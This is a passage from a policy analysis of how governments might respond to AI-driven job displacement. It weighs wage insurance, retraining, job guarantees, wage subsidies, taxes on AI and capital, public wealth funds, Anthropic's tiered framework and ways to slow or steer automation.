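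Because eligibility for wage insurance started at age 50, Hyman and colleagues could compare people just above and just below that age among 76,500 displaced workers. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working in the two years after losing their jobs. Over four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. That is a large gain compared with the average of $68,630 earned by people who just missed qualifying.

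Nearly all of the gain came from people returning to work sooner, and the difference in employment disappeared after four years. Wage insurance didn't help people move into growing industries, as supporters had hoped it would, or lead them to settle for worse jobs, as critics had feared. The programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

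This evidence is better than the evidence for most of the other policies here, but it comes from a programme for which fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new unemployment claims qualified. If millions of displaced workers had the same insurance, some would return to work sooner only by taking jobs that others would have got. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the cost ignores this.

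Wage insurance also works poorly for some people harmed by automation. A graduate who has never been hired has no previous wage to insure. A programmer whose pay falls from $120,000 to $70,000 would earn too much to qualify for the American scheme. And if AI keeps lowering wages, two years of payments would only delay the loss of income.

Several economists want to adapt the trade programme, which paid for training as well as wage insurance, for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a version by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning that would start at about $700 million a year. In 2021 the trade programme spent $441 million on 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each. At that rate, $700 million would help about 34,000 people. By comparison, about a million people would still be looking for work in 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' substantial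 scenario.

Officials would also have to decide who had lost a job to AI. Hyman and colleagues write that investigators needed considerable discretion even to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Insuring everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would avoid the question but cost more.

### Retraining

The trade programme also allows a rough comparison between wage insurance and retraining. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance increased employment in the short run, so it may be the better choice for older workers, who have fewer years left to use a new skill.

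Young people have more to gain from training, but automation can remove the junior jobs where they would get it. Abigail Ball and Cass propose a wage subsidy of $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position, paid to employers from money that now subsidises higher education. Anthropic lists this among policies that might make sense in nearly all scenarios.

The grant would offset some of the risk of losing trained staff to competitors, but it may be too small if software does beginners' work cheaply. Suppose a trainee costs $45,000 a year and does work that software could do for $5,000. In the first year, the firm spends $40,000 more on the trainee than it would on software, or $30,000 more with the grant, and it recovers that money only if the trainee stays long enough.

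The government would also pay for trainees whom firms would have hired anyway. If a programme spends $1 million a year on 100 trainees and firms would have hired 80 of them without it, each of the 20 additional places costs $50,000 a year. A pilot would show how common this is.

Congress has mostly favoured training and better data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, and expresses doubt that training programmes could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived quickly. Senator Brian Schatz has planned a bill that would also give trainees a living stipend and health benefits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). This support would help people who can't afford to stop earning while they train, but they still wouldn't know which skills employers will pay for when they finish.

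### Public jobs

Under a job guarantee, the government offers a job at a fixed wage to anyone who wants one. The government can therefore employ people whom no private firm would hire. Unlike a wage subsidy, a job guarantee also pressures private employers to match the wage.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would create a Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, charities and unions to create jobs in areas such as house building, child care and care for the elderly. Its budget would grow if unemployment rose, so the programme would be easier to expand than one that needs a new law in each crisis. However, it would not guarantee a job to everyone who asks for one.

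The most relevant experiment took place in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes the old factory village of Marienthal. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned people to start earlier or later. Those who started earlier had higher incomes, more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them, though their physical health did not improve. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply.

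Only a few dozen people took part in the randomised comparison, in a rich country where most people had jobs. A national programme would need useful work and competent managers for millions of people, and India's job guarantee reduced insurgent violence mainly where local government could run it well. At $15 an hour, each full-time job would cost $30,000 a year in wages, plus materials and supervision, but the government would save on benefits and gain whatever the workers produced.

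### If labour loses its market value

All these policies are based on the assumption that paid work is worth preserving. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) argues that society should phase out work if machines become so cheap that the market wage falls below what a person needs to survive. Korinek and Juelfs would start with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs, because the economy loses little when they stop working and an hour of free time is worth as much to them as to anyone else. Many welfare systems do the opposite by requiring people with the lowest earning power to work for their benefits.

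Korinek and Juelfs would still subsidise work for two reasons. Work may benefit other people, such as by creating friendships among colleagues or making society more stable. Workers may also undervalue what it does for them, for example when a lonely man turns down a job that would give his days some structure. The right subsidy equals the benefit to others plus the part of their own benefit that workers overlook.

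Suppose an hour of a man's work is worth $1 to an employer and $2 to other people. It also gives him company and routine worth $3, but he values them at only $1. The right subsidy is $4 an hour, $2 for the benefit to others and $2 for the benefit he overlooks. He then works if he values an hour of his free time at less than $6, which is the total value of the work. Cass's formula would pay him $7, so he would work even if he valued his free time at $8 an hour.

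This calculation assumes that the government already gives everyone a fair income in some other way. It currently doesn't, and part of the purpose of a wage subsidy is to provide that income in a way voters will accept. Korinek and Juelfs agree that targeted benefits currently help the poor more efficiently than a basic income would, but they don't want the benefits to depend on working. They add that unconditional payments raise wages by letting people work less, as the negative income tax did in Rothstein's simulation. Once most people need support, Korinek and Juelfs favour an unconditional basic income, which recipients could combine with work they enjoy.

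### The case for work over cash

Cass and Phelps think this undervalues work. In their view, a job gives people self-respect and a place in their community, and whole neighbourhoods suffer when many adults have no work. Cash payments can cover people's rent, but they don't make people feel needed. If that is right, the benefits to others in Korinek and Juelfs's formula could be very large, particularly if work also prevents unrest.

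Korinek and Juelfs cite a survey of research that links job loss to worse health, social withdrawal, family breakdown and poorer results for children at school. They argue that much of this harm depends on what society thinks of people without jobs. Retired people don't work, but retirement generally makes people happier because society accepts that they have earned their rest. New customs and institutions could therefore replace much of what jobs provide, though this might take a generation. They accept that governments may need to support jobs in the meantime for people who want them.

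The comparison with retirement is weaker for the young, who may have no career to look back on. The recent Marienthal experiment suggests that a job can restore status and routine fairly quickly. But its participants chose to take part and did useful work at normal pay, so compulsory or pointless jobs might not have the same effect.

How the government pays a subsidy could matter, even if the amount is the same. Under Phelps's plan, a worker whose labour is worth $1 an hour would see a wage of $8 on her pay slip. Under Cass's, she would see a wage of $1 and a government payment of $7, which might feel more like charity.

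There is hardly any direct evidence on whether wage subsidies reduce unrest. People with a subsidised job have something to lose from unrest, but a law graduate who expected a partnership would probably not feel much better about an $8 job than about a monthly cheque. Subsidies would therefore do little about the frustrated elites whom Turchin considers dangerous.

### The wage at which each policy fails

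Each policy stops making sense at a different market wage. The following limits assume full-time work, today's American poverty lines and a worker who values the lost free time and the trouble of getting to work at $4 per hour worked.

| Policy | Where it stops making sense |
|---|---|
| EITC | Below about $11 an hour, it no longer lifts a single mother of two out of poverty without other help |
| Wage insurance on the trade programme's terms | Below about $5.50 an hour in the new job, a single person is poor even with the maximum payment |
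| Cass's subsidy | Below about $4 an hour, the work is worth less than the worker's time; below about $1, a single person is also poor |
| Retraining | At any wage, if the new job pays too little more than the old one to cover the cost; $20,000 of training needs a gain of $1 an hour for ten years |
| Job guarantee | Never because of the market wage alone, but only if the work is worth less to society than the worker's time, materials and supervision |

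The $4 limit on Cass's subsidy depends on how much an hour of work benefits people other than the employer. If it brings $2 of benefits to the worker's family and neighbours, subsidising it makes sense down to a market wage of $2. If it brings $4 or more, the subsidy makes sense even for someone whose work is worth nothing to an employer, as long as one will hire them.

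## Taxing AI, sharing ownership and slowing adoption

Basic income, wage subsidies and public jobs all need tax revenue, and automation threatens the wages that supply most of it. In the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes raised about a third of US federal revenue. Personal income tax raised about half, and most of the income it taxes is wages. Corporate income tax raised less than a tenth.

Suppose software replaces a clerk who earns $50,000, and that money goes to owners of capital instead. If the government taxes wages at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, it collects $7,500 instead of $12,500, and it may have to support the clerk as well. The owners would have to gain about $83,000 for tax receipts to recover.

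Public finances are therefore most at risk from automation that replaces people without making the economy much richer. If growth is fast, revenue can rise even while the government collects a smaller share of national income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, the same two tax rates would raise $8.7 trillion, compared with $7.0 trillion without AI, although revenue would fall from 21 to 19.5 per cent of GDP.

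### Four scenarios for the federal debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI would affect the federal debt over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. It starts from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Effect on work | Debt in 2056 |
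|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 126% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | Unemployment 1 point higher, participation 1 point lower | About 126% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | 126% |

AI adds twice as much to productivity growth in the last scenario as in the two before it, yet the debt falls no further, because capital income is lightly taxed. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate at 15 per cent. They averaged rates of 10 per cent on ordinary new investments and 28 per cent on existing assets and exceptional profits, then allowed for evasion. If the extra income were taxed at the 25.9 per cent that the richest fifth pay on average, debt would end up at 81 per cent of GDP, below today's level.

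Most of the improvement in these scenarios comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. In the first scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 points of the 39-point fall in debt, and higher revenue for only 2. Dynan and colleagues warn that some of these savings may not materialise, because Congress has usually let most programmes grow with the economy. Congress could spend the savings on displaced workers only if it let pensioners and public services fall behind the rest of the economy.

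The scenarios are also mild. Unemployment rises by at most 2 percentage points over three decades, far less than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030.

### What each tax discourages

| Tax on | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Replacing workers, but also buying machines that help them | Classing a robot as an ordinary machine, or producing abroad |
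| AI use | All uses of AI, including those that help workers | Redefining the taxed unit, or running a free model privately |
| Company profits | Some investment | Moving profits to countries with low taxes |
| Capital gains | Selling assets, and to some extent saving | Never selling, and leaving the assets to heirs |
| Consumption | Spending, and working in order to spend | Spending abroad, or postponing spending |

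The most developed proposal to tax AI use is Representative Greg Casar's bill, which would pay for public jobs. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that the revenue-based charge would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

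Free models are harder to tax because nobody sells their output. Rep. Greg Casar's office says a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people than it used to.

A small tax on AI use would prevent mostly automation that saves employers little. If AI can do a $50,000 job for $10,000, a 3 per cent tax raises the cost to $10,300 and the worker still loses the job. If the AI costs $49,000, the tax raises the cost to $50,470 and the employer keeps the worker. This counts in the tax's favour, because automation that barely saves money creates little new demand for labour. But the tax would also fall on AI that helps workers do more, such as software that helps a nurse treat more patients.

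The tax would raise little at first. Three per cent of $100 billion in sales is $3 billion, enough to pay 100,000 people $30,000 a year. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. They would rather raise taxes on capital in general. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, replies that the tax will raise little only if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong.

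A profits tax has the advantage of sparing companies that use a lot of AI but make no money. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low and neutral taxes, prefers this way of taxing the gains from AI. It warns that ending tax breaks for American data centres could push the centres overseas. But technology companies can easily move profits overseas too, by assigning patents or software to subsidiaries almost anywhere.

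Capital gains taxes miss much of the growth in wealth, because owners pay only when they sell and heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherit. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues assume an effective rate of only 9 per cent for the rich. Taxing gains each year or at death would capture this growth, though valuing a private company every year is difficult.

People pay a consumption tax whatever the source of their money, so it can also tax fortunes that already exist. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely on it more as labour's share of income falls. The tax takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, because the poor spend most of what they have, unless the government exempts a basic amount or returns the money as a grant. It also does little to reduce the political power of billionaires who don't spend their fortunes.

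Governments could make workers cheaper to employ instead of making machines more expensive. Bill Gates complains that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent, but those taxes fund Social Security and are why people think of their pensions as earned.

### When a robot tax should be small or temporary

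Economists have usually opposed taxes on machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government does better to let firms produce as efficiently as possible and then redistribute through other taxes. One condition is that the government can tax different kinds of income separately. In practice, a tax office can see that someone earns $20,000 but can't easily tell whether a machine lowered their pay or they chose to work less.

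Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argued for a temporary robot tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). Their model contains older workers stuck in routine jobs and young people who can still choose an occupation. The tax raises routine workers' pay by reducing the number of robots competing with them, so the government needs to redistribute less through income tax. Once the older workers retire, the best robot tax is zero, because everyone still working chose their occupation knowing about the robots.

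An earlier version of the paper added that, if everyone also receives a basic grant, the tax is worth having only while automation is partial. Once people no longer do any routine work, taxing robots can't raise the pay for it.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax on industrial robots was between 1 and 3.7 per cent of their value, based on estimates of how robots had affected pay at different levels. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation advances, even if inequality rises, because it depends on how much having one fewer robot would help low earners, not on how much harm robots have done so far.

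A small tax on software would barely raise the maximum pay of the report writers in the wage-ceiling example. If the software costs $2 a report, a 3.7 per cent tax would raise that maximum from $6 to $6.22 an hour. Restoring their old pay of $25 an hour would take a tax of more than 300 per cent, which would also make reports about four times as expensive.

Both results depend on assumptions that might not hold with AI. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, young people can always train for work that robots don't do. If AI keeps taking over the occupations they choose, it may never be safe to end the tax.

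### How large a public fund would have to be

Governments could also own part of what replaces labour. A public wealth fund holds shares and other assets for everyone, and can pay out the returns as a dividend. At a 4 per cent return after inflation, the fund must be 25 times as large as its yearly payments. For the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, the sums are:

| Yearly dividend per adult | Total paid each year | Fund needed |
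|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $270 billion | $6.75 trillion |
| $5,000 | $1.35 trillion | $33.75 trillion |
| $12,000 | $3.24 trillion | $81 trillion |

To pay a dividend as large as Andrew Yang's proposed basic income, $12,000 a year, a fund would have to be about two and a half times American GDP. Norway's oil fund, among the largest in the world, is worth about $2 trillion. If the American government put in $270 billion a year and reinvested the returns, it would take about 18 years to fund a dividend of $1,000 a year and 65 years to fund one of $12,000.

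Instead of saving up to buy shares, a public fund proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would take them directly from companies. His bill would make certain AI companies give the fund half their shares, along with voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. If it held half of three companies worth $1 trillion each, each adult would get about $280 a year. More than three companies would probably have to contribute, since the bill covers AI and robotics firms with receipts above $200 million, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*.

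A public fund is more useful as insurance than as an immediate source of income. If AI moves income from wages to capital, people lose as workers but gain as part-owners. This only works if the government buys shares before their prices reflect the gains from AI, and American shares were already expensive by historical standards in August 2026. A fund that borrows to buy them would lose money if the AI boom ended in a crash.

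Dynan and colleagues give several reasons to prefer ownership to a higher tax. A new Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares, and companies avoid taxes to enrich their shareholders, who would include the public. But a government that depends on AI profits has a reason to go easy on AI companies, because it would lose money by slowing automation, even if that protected jobs.

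Individual accounts give people shares of their own. The federal government already puts $1,000 into investment accounts for newborns. At a 4 per cent return, each account would hold about $2,000 when the child turned eighteen, which would help with a course or a deposit but could not replace a wage. People short of money would probably sell first, leaving the shares with people who didn't need the help. A rule against selling would prevent that, but a family facing eviction might reasonably object.

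Either scheme would more directly address the anger about concentrated wealth that the Soufan Center found online than unemployment benefits do. But a few hundred dollars a year would probably not calm anyone.

### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) matches measures to the severity of job losses. At every level, it recommends better statistics on AI and work, a government unit to watch for warning signs, and benefit offices that can handle a sudden rise in claims.

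| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, which could include shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain staff, training grants, job matching |
| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that automatically lasts longer | Help for workers in the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job, rules and incentives to slow displacement |
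| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone | More public spending on work such as care and teaching. Options to study include a basic income, a public wealth fund, and taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

The monthly payments would fill a gap for graduates who have never had a job. The top level is vaguer, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means the unemployment peak of 14.8 per cent in 2020 or the peak of about 25 per cent in 1933. Anthropic also says that measures tying income to employment could do harm if demand for labour fell permanently, yet at the top level it proposes more generous wage insurance, which only people with jobs can receive.

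Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the same day. He suggests that taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax could fund a basic income, and he expects fast growth to create the tax base. Taxing AI companies alone would not raise enough at first. Even a 50 per cent tax would need $6.5 trillion of profits to pay every adult $12,000, and all American companies now earn roughly $4 trillion. In the extreme scenario for 2030, a tax of about 30 per cent on the extra income of all owners of capital would cover the payments. Much of that income would go to companies that use AI, so a tax on AI developers would miss it.

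Anthropic has a financial interest in which policies governments choose. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Anthropic published its plan. Anthropic offers to pay its "fair share" and has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, but the taxes it lists would come only after unemployment broke records, and it doesn't endorse any of them yet. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* points out that the government would end up paying for most of the plan. It suggests judging whether Anthropic is serious by whether it gives the public shares when it lists on the stock market.

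Other proposals would charge AI companies much sooner. Casar's tax would start while unemployment was below 5 per cent. The American Federation of Teachers and the public employees' union AFSCME support it, and both could gain members from new public jobs. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would pay a 10 per cent tax on the AI it uses. OpenAI has described a public wealth fund without endorsing a particular design, and Sam Altman has discussed public ownership with Sanders.

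### When unemployment is the wrong trigger

Anthropic's plan could fail to respond to the kind of exclusion that creates an underclass. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI permanently displaces about 6 per cent of workers, roughly ten million people. Most of them leave the labour force, so unemployment rises by only 2 points. From a starting rate of about 4 per cent, it would reach about 6 per cent, below the 10 per cent at which Anthropic's plan would expand unemployment insurance.

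Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, pay and the labour share, but its main trigger is still unemployment. Windfall Trust thinks hiring and participation might be better measures, because a fall in hiring is an early warning and people who never find a first job may never count as unemployed.

Some legislators have chosen more sensitive triggers. According to PolicyRisk, Casar's tax would follow U-4, a broader unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. U-4 still leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for a year. Senator Brian Schatz's planned bill would start a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two quarters (Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*). The fourth scenario would eventually trigger that response.

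Participation is also a flawed measure because it falls when people retire. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job avoids this problem but misses most new graduates, so a second measure would have to cover people in their early twenties who are neither working nor studying. An ordinary recession could also set off the trigger. This hardly matters for benefits, since people need help then too, but an automatic tax rise is riskier because it would raise companies' costs in the middle of a slump that AI may not have caused.

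### Slowing and steering automation

Slower automation lets more people leave an occupation by choice. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, 40 of whom leave each year, and AI can do half its work. If employers cut 500 jobs in two years, 80 people leave anyway and 420 are dismissed. If employers spread the cuts over twelve and a half years, they need not dismiss anyone. They would hire no beginners in that time, but young people would at least have warning and could train for something else.

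Tax credits for keeping staff are one way to slow AI adoption. Anthropic acknowledges that similar schemes have preserved jobs during shocks but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. The credits also do nothing for young people who don't yet have a job.

Several states have banned some uses of AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that Illinois passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills elsewhere would protect truck drivers and media workers. Unions can also win limits on AI, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after their 2023 strike. But under 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Protection therefore tends to go to organised professions and not to office clerks, while everyone outside those professions pays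 more for their services.

A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't. Anthropic says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment were around 10 per cent, provided the rules applied to every firm.

In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz propose changing the direction of technology as well as its speed, by favouring innovations that raise demand for labour, especially for low-paid workers. An example is a tool that lets a nursing assistant do some of a doctor's tasks, rather than one that replaces the assistant. Steering is worth more when a government is bad at redistributing money, because people then depend more on their wages. But its value eventually falls as machines make labour less valuable, and beyond a certain point redistribution is the better policy. Governments would also have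 to guess which inventions will help workers, and a tool that helps nursing assistants this year may replace them in five years.

Steering AI has wide support in principle. On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for institutions to direct AI towards complementing people. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic. The four-sentence statement warns of "large-scale job displacement" while also raising the prospect of major gains in living standards, Newsday reported. Within days it had almost 2,000 signatories, among them Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios. The statement shows that many economists now take the risk seriously. They could agree partly because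 it doesn't name a tax, a benefit or a limit on AI, but that also means it gives little guidance on what to do.

Displaced workers might demand a more drastic measure, an international ban on research into AI models more capable than today's, and could give it mass support. A ban would give them a definite goal, as destroying threshing machines did for the labourers of 1830. The votes against data centres suggest that hostility to AI can win elections.

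However, a ban on new models would leave the existing ones in use, so a clerk already replaced by one would not get her job back. The people with most to gain are workers the next model would replace, who still have jobs, colleagues and sometimes a union. They may be easier to organise than the unemployed, who in Marienthal gave up politics. But they would have to act before the losses they feared happened, and would need allies in every country able to build such models, including some where workers can't vote a government out.

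The AI Futures Project has described a less complete restriction, in which the United States and China would cap computing power and let companies trade permits to use it. The permits would also raise money for public support. Windfall Trust reports two objections. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought fears that computing power would pile up while research was restricted, so progress would be explosive if the deal collapsed. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permits could fund a larger welfare state. The plan also would not protect workers from displacement, because companies could still use AI widely outside the riskiest fields.

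### Countries that cannot tax the companies

A government can tax the AI services its own residents buy, much as many already tax foreign streaming services. That doesn't help when the customers are abroad. If an American bank replaces a Philippine call centre with American software, the buyer and the seller are both in the United States, and the Philippines has no sale to tax.

The Philippine outsourcing industry earns roughly $40 billion a year. The country would need a $100 billion fund, close to a year of national government spending, to replace even a tenth of that with a 4 per cent return on foreign shares. Rich countries can insure themselves by buying stakes in foreign AI companies, but the countries that most need this insurance are the least able to afford it.

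Poor countries as a whole have fewer jobs exposed to AI than rich ones. But many families there live on money from relatives abroad, and Arul Murugan and colleagues found that this increases their exposure to AI, according to Windfall Trust's summary of their study. For example, a family in Manila can lose its income when a cousin in California loses an office job.

Only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites. The company recommends that governments build payment and identity systems now so they can expand support quickly. Such systems would make it easier to distribute money from abroad, but no treaty obliges the countries that tax AI companies to send any. Aid depends on the donor's politics and can stop suddenly, as the closure of USAID in 2025 showed.
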